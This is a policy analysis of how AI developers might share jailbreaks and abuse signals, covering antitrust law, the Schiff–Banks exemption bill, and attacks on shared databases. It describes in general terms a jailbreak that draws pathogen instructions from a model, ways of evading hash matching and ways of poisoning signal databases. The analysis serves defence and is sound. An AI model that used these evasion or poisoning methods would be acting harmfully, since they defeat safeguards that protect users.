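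## Whether competition law permits the sharing

Even where privacy law lets C send A and B the scammers' email addresses, competition law limits what the three companies may tell one another and do together, because they are rivals. In the United States, C can probably warn A and B safely if each decides for itself how to respond. The companies would run a much greater legal risk if they agreed to ban anyone whom any one of them had banned.

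The main American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", so companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Companies fear private lawsuits as well as the government, because a customer or rival who wins can collect three times the loss.

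### Exchanging information with a competitor

Courts usually judge an exchange of information by its effects. They are most suspicious when competitors share current prices, costs or production plans, because companies that know these can stop undercutting one another without agreeing to. They are less suspicious of information that helps companies avoid being cheated.

In 1925, the Supreme Court rejected a government suit against cement makers who shared information about their customers, reasoning that sellers may share facts to protect themselves from fraud. The makers guaranteed builders a price for the cement that a particular job needed. Some builders signed such contracts with several makers for the same job and, if the price rose, took far more cement at the guaranteed price than the job required. The makers told one another about these contracts so that each could check for duplicates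 and refuse to deliver the surplus. They also exchanged lists of customers who paid late, with no agreement on how to treat those customers.

Sharing a jailbreak carries even less risk under competition law. If a developer warns its rivals about the half-finished exam paper that gets a model to give pathogen instructions, they learn nothing about its prices or customers. Each rival that blocks the jailbreak has a safer product and no reason to charge more for it. Some risk remains if the warning includes details such as the abilities and release date of an unreleased model, but the sender can leave those out. The Frontier Model Forum also limits how members may use what they receive, which helps reduce this risk.

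Account signals can reveal more about a business. If a developer sent its rivals a full list of its corporate customers to check for distillers, the rivals would also learn which customers to poach. Private set intersection would hide the names, but C would still learn how many addresses B had submitted, and if the companies ran the check every week, C could track the growth of B's business. B could prevent this by adding a varying number of invented addresses.

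### When a shared list becomes a boycott

A company acting alone may normally choose whom to serve. When competitors agree to refuse the same customer or supplier, lawyers call it a group boycott, and good intentions are a weak defence.

The nearest precedent for joint action against distillation is a 1941 Supreme Court case about dress designs. In the 1930s, American makers of original designs were losing sales to cheap copies, so they formed a guild whose members refused to supply any shop that stocked copies. The Court ruled against the guild and added that even if copying had been illegal in every state, the makers could not band together to police it themselves. The ruling is a concern for a developer that wants its rivals to join it in cutting off DeepSeek, because the target is a competitor, the complaint is about copying, and the companies would be enforcing their own rules.

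The law has become less strict since then. In a 1985 case about office-supply shops, the Supreme Court held that a boycott is not automatically illegal unless, for example, its members have market power or control something that a rival needs to compete. A distiller could still argue that the leading American developers control such a thing, but it would have to explain to a court why it had opened thousands of fraudulent accounts.

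Scammers don't compete with anyone in the AI industry, so a joint refusal to serve them would hardly affect competition. An innocent business cut off along with them would have a stronger claim under competition law. If developers agreed to cut off a routing service such as OpenRouter because people had used it to distill their models, a judge might suspect that they wanted to stop it from helping customers compare prices.

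Independent decisions matter because the Sherman Act's rule on restraints of trade applies only to agreements. In one case, several finance companies that guaranteed clothing suppliers against unpaid bills shared their views of a struggling retailer, Factory 2-U, and sometimes how much credit they planned to allow it. After the retailer went bankrupt, the trustee for its creditors sued them. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2011 because exchanging views on a customer's credit is not illegal in itself and the alleged facts did not show an agreement to cut the retailer off.

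C should therefore send the reasons for its suspicion and ask for nothing in return. B should record what it found on its own service and why it acted. If B sometimes keeps a customer C has banned, that is good evidence that the two have no agreement. Lantern's requirement that recipients find a breach of their own rules before acting thus protects the companies as well as innocent users.

| What the developers do | Legal risk in the United States | Main reason |
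|---|---|---|
| Describe a jailbreak to one another | Low | It reveals nothing about prices, customers or plans |
| Send account signals with reasons, and let each recipient decide | Fairly low | It resembles the warnings that cement makers and lenders exchanged |
| Agree that every member will ban an account that one member has flagged | Higher, especially if the target is a competitor | It is a joint refusal to serve |
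| Agree to cut off a routing service or reseller | High if the service also has honest customers | It may reduce price competition |
| Agree to delay new models | High | It limits what competitors offer |

### What the agencies have advised

American security companies had similar worries about sharing hostile network addresses. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce competition law, issued a joint statement to reassure them. According to Just Security, the agencies found that lawyers had been advising companies against sharing, and wrote that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans.

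The same reasoning covers jailbreaks and most behaviour signals, but it applies less easily to a list of customers. The agencies wrote it for computer security, so a lawyer advising on romance scams can only argue by analogy.

In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their broader 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to Just Security, this increased developers' uncertainty. The effect may have been modest for the largest developers, because the guidelines' "safety zone" covered only collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. But the agencies had also explained in the guidelines how they would assess collaborations outside that zone, and they published no replacement.

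The agencies have since asked for public comments on a replacement. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several other organisations urged them to address AI. The agencies had issued no guidance on cooperation over AI risks when Just Security published its article in the summer of 2026, and antitrust experts were still asking for it in November.

A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Just Security objects that both often take months. That delay is a serious problem for a researcher who has just found a flaw and wants to call a counterpart at another company. It matters less for a permanent database, since the members could get one letter about its rules before it opened and then send thousands of signals under those rules.

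### The Schiff–Banks bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to settle the matter by statute. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would create an exemption from competition law for companies that cooperate against six kinds of risk:

- A hostile state, or an organisation that it owns, controls or directs, steals, distils, weaponises or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security. Just Security lists the states as China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.
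- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health.
- AI substantially weakens people's ability to oversee it or shut it down.
- AI improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above or that benefits a hostile state.

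The exemption lets companies exchange information about these risks and help one another with software, data or staff. It also lets them agree to delay or otherwise limit the release, development or use of AI to reduce the risks, but such agreements require prior written notice to the Justice Department's antitrust division. A company that only shared a jailbreak would not have to give notice. A summary by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, describes the notice as necessary before "any coordinated action", which is broader than the bill's requirement.

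Both branches require an "exclusive purpose", which the bill defines to mean that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action may serve other ends. This could cause trouble in distillation cases, because a warning about a distiller protects both national security and the sender's revenue, and an opposing lawyer would ask which the sender intended. Information-sharing must also be in good faith.

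The exemption also requires the recipient to use what it receives for a security purpose and to have reasonable internal controls on other uses. In the pathogen example, B could give the exam-paper trick to the staff who build its safeguards, but it would lose the exemption if it had nothing to stop its sales team from telling customers that C's model was unsafe.

The bill makes the exemption an affirmative defence, so a company that is sued must show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for the purpose the bill allows. A developer could still face a lawsuit and have to hand over its emails before it won. Placing the burden of proof on the company makes the exemption harder to abuse, but it would reassure cautious lawyers less than outright immunity.

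The government can also ask a court to stop conduct that violates competition law. A company that has proved its good faith is protected from such an order unless the Justice Department shows that the cooperation would probably increase the listed risks overall. Companies might lose this protection if they shared a collection of working jailbreaks and guarded it badly.

Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts stay illegal under the information-sharing part of the bill, so it would not protect an agreed ban list. But the bill does not repeat this exclusion for agreements that limit AI's "use". Developers could argue that a joint ban on a distiller is such a limit, and that they may adopt it after giving notice. They would have to have described the risk and the scope of the restriction, but would not need the department's approval. The department would have to keep the notice from the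 public, so an innocent company on the list might never see the notice.

### What the bill would cover

The list of risks decides most cases.

| Case | Would the exemption apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that gets instructions for making a pathogen | Yes | It could substantially help someone make a biological weapon |
| Signals about hackers attacking a power grid with AI | Yes | Critical infrastructure and cyber weapons are both on the list |
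| Distillation by a company that the Chinese government directs | Yes, if it significantly threatens national security | The bill names distillation |
| Distillation by a Chinese company without proven government direction | Uncertain | The developers would have to show that the copying benefits the state or creates another listed risk |
| Distillation by an American start-up | Probably not | No hostile state is involved, unless the copied model could help with weapons |
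| A romance scam by ordinary criminals | No | Fraud is not on the list |
| The same scam run for North Korea | Probably | Unauthorised use of AI for a hostile state's benefit counts |
| Techniques for getting past self-harm or grooming safeguards | No | Neither harm is on the list |

The two distillation rows about Chinese companies could matter a great deal in practice. Anthropic has good evidence that DeepSeek and Moonshot did the copying, but little evidence about whether the Chinese government directed it. The developers might not need to prove government direction if they could show that a copied model would substantially help people build cyber weapons. They would bear the burden of proof on either point.

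In the two romance-scam rows, C often cannot tell at first whether thirty scammers in an office work for themselves or for a state, so its lawyers would not know whether the exemption applied until the investigation was nearly over.

Leaving a kind of sharing off the list does not make it illegal. The ordinary rules still apply, and under them a warning about fraud is fairly safe. But a list can make lawyers more nervous about whatever it omits. If Congress exempts warnings about weapons and does not mention scams, a company's lawyer may infer that warnings about scams need an exemption and lack one. Congress could prevent this by stating in the Act that it does not make any other sharing unlawful.

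The bill would cover any companies that cooperate, including cloud providers and small developers that are not members of the Frontier Model Forum. It would change only competition law, so it would not clarify whether a hashed prompt counts as content under the Stored Communications Act.

### What became of the bill in Congress

In June, a month before Schiff and Banks introduced their text, Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, offered a similar amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). It lists the same six risks in slightly different words. The main difference is in enforcement. Under Latta's text, developers that planned a delay would have to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and either agency could remove the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or were unreasonably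 anticompetitive. The Senate text leaves more of that decision to a court, so it would give developers firmer protection.

The separate bills have made no visible progress since they were referred to committee. The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)*. Its House counterpart went to the House Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914 (119th)* lists the same date.

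Reports conflict on whether the defence bill includes the exemption. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg story of 15 September, cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Congress had added the exemption to the bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) reported for Semafor, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators "had secured" the exemption earlier in the year. That wording and the headline's "sought" suggest that they may since have lost it.

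On 6 October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) described the House and Senate as still reconciling their versions of the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a version that the full House had passed with one that had only come out of a Senate committee. It remains unclear whether the final bill will contain the exemption, so developers should plan as if it will not.

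### Whether developers need an exemption

Supporters of a statute argue mainly that agency guidance cannot protect companies from everyone who might sue. Guidance describes how two federal agencies intend to act, and it does not bind private plaintiffs. Just Security adds that guidance would not stop claims under state law. The Schiff–Banks bill would cover state competition laws as far as they are consistent with federal law. Supporters also point to the security industry, where the 2014 statement left enough doubt that Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 20 months later. Just Security concedes that this Act may not have changed much of what was legal, but values it for making the law clearer.

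In the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), Tim Schnabel calls the legislation urgent. He is president of the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors on the text. The other supporters there include Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which are rarely on the same side. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argues that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". Even people who doubt that competition law is the real obstacle could accept this, because if developers still shared little after Congress had exempted them, the explanation would have to be something else, such as rivalry or cost.

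OpenAI's position is evidence that antitrust law is a smaller obstacle than supporters of the bill think. Chris Lehane, its global policy chief, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. He compared this to airlines, which have long helped one another with safety. But Lehane did not say what the three companies were exchanging, and OpenAI has an obvious reason to call the talks lawful, since it is already taking part in them. All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and in June its members were still avoiding the subject of how to counter distillation. The companies may have taken different legal advice since then, or chosen subjects with less legal risk.

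Most antitrust experts on a panel convened by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce would also do without a statute. Their most common answer in *AI & Antitrust*, published on 17 November 2026, was that developers need no exemption but would benefit from guidance. One expert recalled that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it when technology changes, whereas a statute may fix rules that soon become obsolete. A third thought a business review letter would suit the issue but had doubts about "today's antitrust agencies". At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

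These answers are weaker evidence about sharing signals than they seem. The Chamber does not name the experts or say how many gave each answer, and it asked whether competition law should allow rivals to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities, not whether they may warn one another of scammers or jailbreaks. An expert who opposes an exemption for a joint slowdown might well support one for warnings, or think warnings are so clearly legal that they don't need an exemption.

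For signals alone, guidance is probably the better first step. The agencies could update the 2014 statement in a few pages, say that it covers jailbreaks, fraud and distillation, and explain that recipients must decide independently. This guidance would help with the harms the Schiff–Banks bill leaves out. A statute would add the most for account signals about distillers, because a distiller is a competitor and may have the money to sue.

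### Agreeing to slow down

Much of the argument in the autumn of 2026 was about restraining work on the most advanced AI systems rather than sharing signals of harmful conversations. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to show such restraint, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI soon welcomed it. The Associated Press reported that month that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one.

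On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers would have to prove that the companies actually agreed, because several executives can praise the same essay without coordinating.

If the companies did agree to hold back better models, their customers would lose a benefit of competition. Safety may be a poor legal defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. One of the Chamber's experts cited this case as a reason courts may be unable to weigh safety against lost competition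 at all.

None of this applies to C's warning about the scammers. A and B would keep selling the same models at the same prices to everyone else. A developer that stops fraud faster may even win customers from its slower competitors.

The Schiff–Banks bill blurs the distinction by putting warnings and joint delays in a single exemption. Just Security defends this on the grounds that a company might delay a model's wide release to keep distillers away from it, which would achieve little if a rival released a similar model at once. That is a reasonable argument for allowing some delays, but the single exemption ties warnings, which are fairly uncontroversial, to delays, which are very controversial. In April the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, but in September Trump dismissed the fears behind the proposed slowdown as "a hoax". Congress might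 find it easier to pass the information-sharing part alone.

Developers can keep discussions of signals separate from discussions of release plans without waiting for Congress. Plaintiffs trying to prove a secret agreement look for meetings where rivals could have made one, and a regular meeting about signals would be an obvious candidate. The companies could keep minutes, have a lawyer end any discussion of launch dates, and send fraud investigators and security engineers instead of the executives who decide on releases.

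### Exchanging information under EU law

An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking it.

The Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, distinguish information exchanges that restrict competition "by object", where the Commission need not prove any actual effect, from those that do so "by effect". Telling a rival about future prices is a restriction by object. A single exchange can be enough, and EU law presumes that a company that receives such information and stays in the market will use it. If C mentioned its planned prices during a call about scammers, A and B should therefore object immediately and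 record that they did. Sharing a jailbreak or a scammer's email address would normally be a problem only if it restricted competition by effect, and it is hard to see how it could.

The closest European case on sharing a list of customers is *Asnef-Equifax*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2006. Spanish banks wanted to run a shared register showing how customers had repaid their loans. The court held that such a register does not in principle restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, the register does not reveal which lender supplied the information, and every lender can use it on equal terms. The court also assumed that banks would treat the register as one piece of information among others and decide for themselves whether to lend.

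AI developers would meet these conditions less easily than the banks did. A few companies provide most of the leading models, so a regulator might consider the market concentrated. A forum that admitted only the largest developers could put smaller ones at a disadvantage, because users banned from the large services would move to theirs. Fair and open membership rules would reduce this risk.

Hiding the sender's name makes it harder for B to ask C about the evidence and for a wrongly flagged user to know whom to challenge. A neutral operator could keep C's name from the other members, pass B's questions to C, and disclose the name to whoever handles the user's appeal. The Commission's guidelines suggest using an independent trustee to handle sensitive data between competitors.

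Article 101 still allows an exchange that restricts competition if it produces real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Fewer romance scams would be a plausible benefit for consumers. As under privacy law, C should send the addresses only to A and B, since sending them more widely would go further than necessary. The companies have to assess for themselves whether they meet these conditions. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, and a shared database of chatbot signals would be a good candidate.

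## How adversaries could exploit shared signals

Even if a database is lawful, scammers who learn what is in it can change their methods to avoid a match. Someone could also plant false entries, known as poisoning, so that members act against innocent users. A member could leak the contents, and a government could demand access or insist on adding its own entries. The evidence for these dangers comes from older systems that share malware samples, image hashes, internet addresses and copyright claims.

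### Evasion

Suppose the invented scam group discovers that C has shared a fingerprint of the group's payment message. If A, B and C all rely on that fingerprint, the group can get past all three by rewriting one message. Three detectors that worked differently would be harder to evade. The scammers may not need to see the list of shared fingerprints to work out what to change, because they can compare the accounts they lose with the accounts they keep.

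Small changes to a picture can hide it from systems that match images. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of plans to search people's devices for illegal material, cites a study that found nearly invisible changes that would hide 99.9% of its test images from perceptual hashing. A change that defeats one kind of hash is also likely to defeat others, so using several helps a company less than it might expect.

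Prompts are probably easier to disguise than pictures. An altered picture has to look much like the original to be worth sending, whereas a scammer can change every word of a request. Payment cards and servers are harder to replace than wording, so account and behaviour signals should stay useful for longer than prompt signals.

Developers can make it harder for scammers to work out what is on a shared list by waiting a few days after a match and then closing all of a group's accounts at once. The scammers would struggle to tell which message or card gave them away, but their victims could lose more money in the meantime. Each developer should also keep a detector that it doesn't share, so that a trick that evades the shared signals doesn't work against every developer.

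### Poisoning

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging harmless files as malware, which affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Jia and Batchelder (2013), who worked at Microsoft, explain that a day earlier someone had poisoned the company's automated systems with hundreds of clean files containing fragments of the patterns that antivirus companies use to recognise malware. Microsoft corrected the errors within eight hours.

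The attacker also spread the doctored files through the industry by submitting them anonymously to VirusTotal, a service that passes suspicious files to security companies. Many companies shared the files further and added detections of their own. The slide deck *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) reports that a second wave of about 2,000 junk files began in late April. Two crafted files reached the collection that AV-Test, which rates antivirus products, used in its August tests. Nobody identified the attacker. Batchelder told Reuters that the whole industry was vulnerable because "our systems were based on trust".

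A database of prompts could fail in a similar way if its members accepted entries automatically. Checking an entry would be harder than checking a suspicious file. An antivirus company can run the file to see what it does, but running a prompt doesn't show a developer what its sender intended.

An attacker may be able to exploit shared signals without submitting any. In October 2024 someone forged internet traffic so that servers belonging to Tor, a network that helps people browse anonymously, appeared to be probing other computers. This set off automated complaints to the companies hosting the servers. The attacker apparently wanted to get the servers' addresses onto blocklists, according to *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024). A few servers went offline temporarily before Tor's supporters helped find and stop the source in November.

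Framing someone by using a false address would not work well against a chatbot. The trick works only when the sender needs no reply, and someone using a chatbot has to receive the answers. A criminal could still frame an honest company by copying its prompts or using its payment card.

Perceptual hashes allow another kind of false match. When researchers published the code of NeuralHash, the perceptual hash in Apple's abandoned plan to check iCloud pictures, others took less than 48 hours to construct images that matched unrelated ones. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) notes that researchers have forced such matches for PhotoDNA and PDQ too. An attacker could use such a match to make a harmless picture trigger an alarm. *Bugs in our Pockets* also warns that someone could submit a genuine abuse image altered so that its hash matches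 that of, for example, a photograph of a protest.

Modern cryptographic hashes of prompts would resist attempts to force a false match, because nobody knows a practical way to write a different text with the same hash. Embeddings and similarity hashes can catch reworded prompts, but they give an attacker more room to force a false match.

Attackers can also make true warnings useless. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018) describes how attackers can falsely report that a genuine warning is wrong, so that software trusts it less. *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (2022) warns that attackers can bury real entries under a flood of false ones. If a developer's reviewers can check 200 entries a day and an attacker adds 2,000 false ones, a real warning at the back of the queue waits ten days.

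### False copyright claims on YouTube

Copyright removal requests on YouTube show how often people lie when a false report can benefit them. Anyone can submit a request through a public form. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, abusive requests targeted over 6% of the videos named in requests made through this form between July and December 2023.

YouTube's Content ID system compares uploads with reference files from copyright owners, much as a database of prompts would compare requests with shared entries. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* explains that YouTube admits only a few thousand vetted users, partly because one bad reference file can produce thousands of false claims. Vetting seems to help. In 2021, fewer than 1% of Content ID requests were invalid or abusive, compared with about 15% of those made through YouTube's public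 form, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. But some wrongful claims probably go uncounted because the uploader never objects.

People have a stronger motive to make false copyright claims on YouTube than they would to plant false signals in a shared database of prompts. A false claimant can collect a video's advertising revenue, and in 2021 US prosecutors charged two men with taking millions of dollars this way. Someone who plants a false signal about a chatbot user earns nothing directly, though a company might profit if its rival lost access to a model. Developers should therefore take particular care with entries about businesses that compete with the sender or its customers.

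### Requiring more than one report

Members could refuse to act until several of them report the same thing. Suppose a database has five members, each of which notices a real campaign with probability 0.4 and accepts a planted false signal with probability 0.05.

The chance that all five miss a campaign is 0.6^5, or about 8%, so acting on one report catches 92% of campaigns. The chance that all five reject a plant is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so it also admits 23% of plants. Requiring two reports excludes the cases in which exactly one member reports, which are 5 × 0.4 × 0.6^4, or 26%, of campaigns and 5 × 0.05 × 0.95^4, or 20%, of plants. This stricter rule catches 66% of campaigns and admits only 2% of plants.

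The last column below assumes that one of the five members is corrupt and always vouches for the plant.

| Reports required | Real campaigns caught | Plants admitted | Plants admitted with one corrupt member |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 92% | 23% | 100% |
| Two | 66% | 2% | 19% |
| Three | 32% | 0.1% | 1% |

These figures assume that members decide independently. If an attacker plants the same signal with several members that use the same check, a plant that fools one will fool the others, and the second report adds no protection. The two-report rule also fails if a second member repeats the first one's report, because the database then admits 23% of plants again. Even with independent members, an attacker who tried 100 different plants would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one past the rule.

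The two-report rule would also miss the scam group, since only C has seen the requests for money. A sensible compromise is to require two independent reports before software blocks anything, but let a single report start a human review.

### Members that copy, cheat or make mistakes

Security companies have copied one another's false reports. In an experiment that the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky publicised in 2010, a German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky's software considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies were flagging the files, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Dr.Web, a competitor, ran a similar test, sending clean files to a testing laboratory and saying that they were clean. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half the products did.

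Both companies wanted to embarrass rivals that relied on other people's work. But no company can examine everything itself, and dividing up the work is one of the main reasons to share. The harm came from treating another company's opinion as new evidence. Microsoft responded to the 2013 attack by asking companies to attest where their samples came from and changing its automated rules to stop giving credit for detections. AI developers could likewise have each sender state whether it saw the activity on its own service, and count only first-hand reports towards the two.

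A member might also deliberately mislead the others. In 2015 former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that the company had tricked competitors' products into flagging good files. Kaspersky denied it, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the attack on Microsoft. Kaspersky Lab (2015) said that it had itself been a victim of bad files in 2012, and that leading antivirus companies had met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to compare what they knew and agree on a response. The companies therefore relied on sharing to deal with false detections that sharing had helped to spread.

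Someone has to be able to remove false entries. According to the Tech Coalition, Lantern's members can remove only signals they uploaded themselves, so they can't delete each other's warnings, whether true or false. A database for AI developers could let a neutral operator suspend a disputed entry while the sender produces its evidence.

### Leaks of working jailbreaks

A warning that contains a working jailbreak can also teach someone to misuse a model. Microsoft faces a similar problem with its Active Protections Program, which gives about 100 security companies details of flaws in its software up to five days before the public learns of them. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member for disclosing example attack code, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025).

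In 2025 Microsoft investigated whether another leak had helped hackers attack SharePoint, its document-sharing software. The attacks compromised more than 400 systems. Microsoft had notified members of the flaw on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and attackers were exploiting it as early as 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. The timing is suspicious, but the hackers could have learned of the flaw another way, since a researcher had demonstrated it at a hacking contest in May.

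Microsoft then limited the early warnings it gives members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China, as Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported. Those members now receive a general written description of a flaw instead of working attack code, according to Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*.

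Microsoft's programme is the closest of these comparisons to a repository of jailbreaks. A leaked jailbreak may stay useful for longer than a leaked software flaw, because nobody can recall or update every copy of a model that people have downloaded. Developers could follow Microsoft and send some members only a description of a jailbreak, but those members would then lack the working examples that make technique signals so useful. Sending only descriptions makes most sense for jailbreaks that help with weapons, where one leak could do the most damage.

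If a list of accounts leaked, the people on it could suffer harm that a company couldn't undo by correcting the entry. BSR warned that people named in Lantern's database could face vigilante attacks or wrongful detention.

### Pressure from governments

A government could demand signals from members, as BSR foresaw, or try to influence what goes into the database. For example, BSR suggested that political pressure might lead American companies to ban material about transgender health in the name of child safety and then share signals about it through Lantern.

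Governments have already used filters in this way. In 2009 China required computers sold there to carry Green Dam, a program its makers advertised as a pornography filter. *Bugs in our Pockets* recounts that it also looked for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. Political searches would be easier with a database of prompts than with one of pictures, because the prompt database already contains text and would need only a few more words.

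Apple's plan for checking pictures would have added a hash to its list only if child-safety organisations in two separate jurisdictions had supplied it, to prevent a single government from manipulating the list. *Bugs in our Pockets* objects that governments can collude, and asks what Apple would have done with a list from Russia and Belarus. Apple could also have dropped the rule under pressure.

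The two-report rule would protect AI developers even less from a government if all the members were American, as the Frontier Model Forum's six are, because the US government could pressure all of them. Admitting companies from other countries would make it harder for one government to control the entries, but more governments could then order a member to hand over the contents. It would be safer to let foreign organisations review new entries without giving them a copy of the whole list.

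### What the defences cost

No single defence deals with all these threats, and most slow the exchange down or make it less open.

| Defence | What it helps prevent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording who added an entry, when and on what evidence | Anonymous plants and copied reports | Members learn more about one another's detection, and a leak reveals more |
| Expiry dates | Plants and mistakes that stay in force for years | Staff have to renew entries about long campaigns |
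| Trust weights, which count reliable members' reports for more | Plants by new or careless members | New developers' true warnings have less effect, and a patient attacker can earn trust first |
| Tiers of access | Leaks of the most dangerous material | Small developers, which may need the most help, may receive the least |
| Decoy entries | Secret copying and leaking | Staff have to make sure that no decoy matches a real user |
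| Human review before action | Harm from plants that get into the database | Hours or days of delay |

Decoys would let AI developers repeat the antivirus experiments safely. The operator could add the address of a test account that it owns and has used only for harmless requests. A member that closed the account probably hadn't checked it first. To trace leaks, the operator could give each member a slightly different decoy and watch for them outside the group.

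Members' feedback can help set the trust weights. MISP, a platform for sharing cyber-threat information, lets members record that they have seen an entry on their own systems or that it is a false positive. *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms* (2019) shows that false-positive reports jumped on one day in November 2017, probably because of a spam campaign. A jump like that could warn an operator of an attack. But attackers can manipulate feedback too, as spammers do when they send spam to their own accounts and mark it "not spam".

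An easier defence is to compare new entries with material that members know to be harmless. In 2015 VirusTotal began checking antivirus detections against files supplied by large software companies. It found over 6,000 false positives in the first week, when only Microsoft had supplied files, according to Virus Bulletin's *VirusTotal project aims to remediate false positives* (2015). AI developers could each test new fingerprints against a million ordinary prompts on their own servers and hold back any that matched many of them. This would catch a planted fingerprint aimed at a popular template, but probably not one aimed at a small company or an obscure political group.

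### Keeping entries secret and the operators accountable

Attackers find it harder to avoid or poison a list when they know little about it. CNAS therefore advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation not to publish detailed detection methods, because distillers could use them as a guide. But secrecy also hides wrong entries, as critics of GIFCT's database complained. *Bugs in our Pockets* concludes that this kind of secrecy is "incompatible with accountability".

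BSR considered both dangers and suggested that Lantern publish some information and show more to a select group. The public figures should include the number of unsubstantiated signals, wrongful account removals and government requests, BSR said. It also recommended outside audits and access for trusted researchers. AI developers could publish the same figures and their rules for adding entries without telling scammers which messages or cards to change.

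An auditor could read a random sample of entries and the conversations behind them. This should be easier than auditing child-abuse images, which few people may legally view, though the auditor would have to protect users' privacy. A sample gives a good estimate of how often members make ordinary mistakes, but it is unlikely to catch a few deliberately planted entries. If a database of a million entries contained 20 political ones, a random sample of 500 would have only about a 1% chance of including any of them. The auditor would also have to search the whole database for sensitive topics, which is impossible if the database holds only hashes.

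*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) proposes cryptographic ways for outside groups to certify a secret list of hashes and for its operator to prove that particular lawful material is not on it. A civil-liberties group could ask the operator to prove that a protest slogan is not on the list. If the list contains exact hashes of text, however, the proof would cover only the wording the group asked about.

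Users who lose their accounts need an explanation even if the entries stay secret. C could tell a banned customer that it suspects a romance scam and that another company's signal contributed to the decision, without revealing which message or payment card matched. An innocent customer could then dispute the accusation, and a scammer would learn little about how to avoid the next match.
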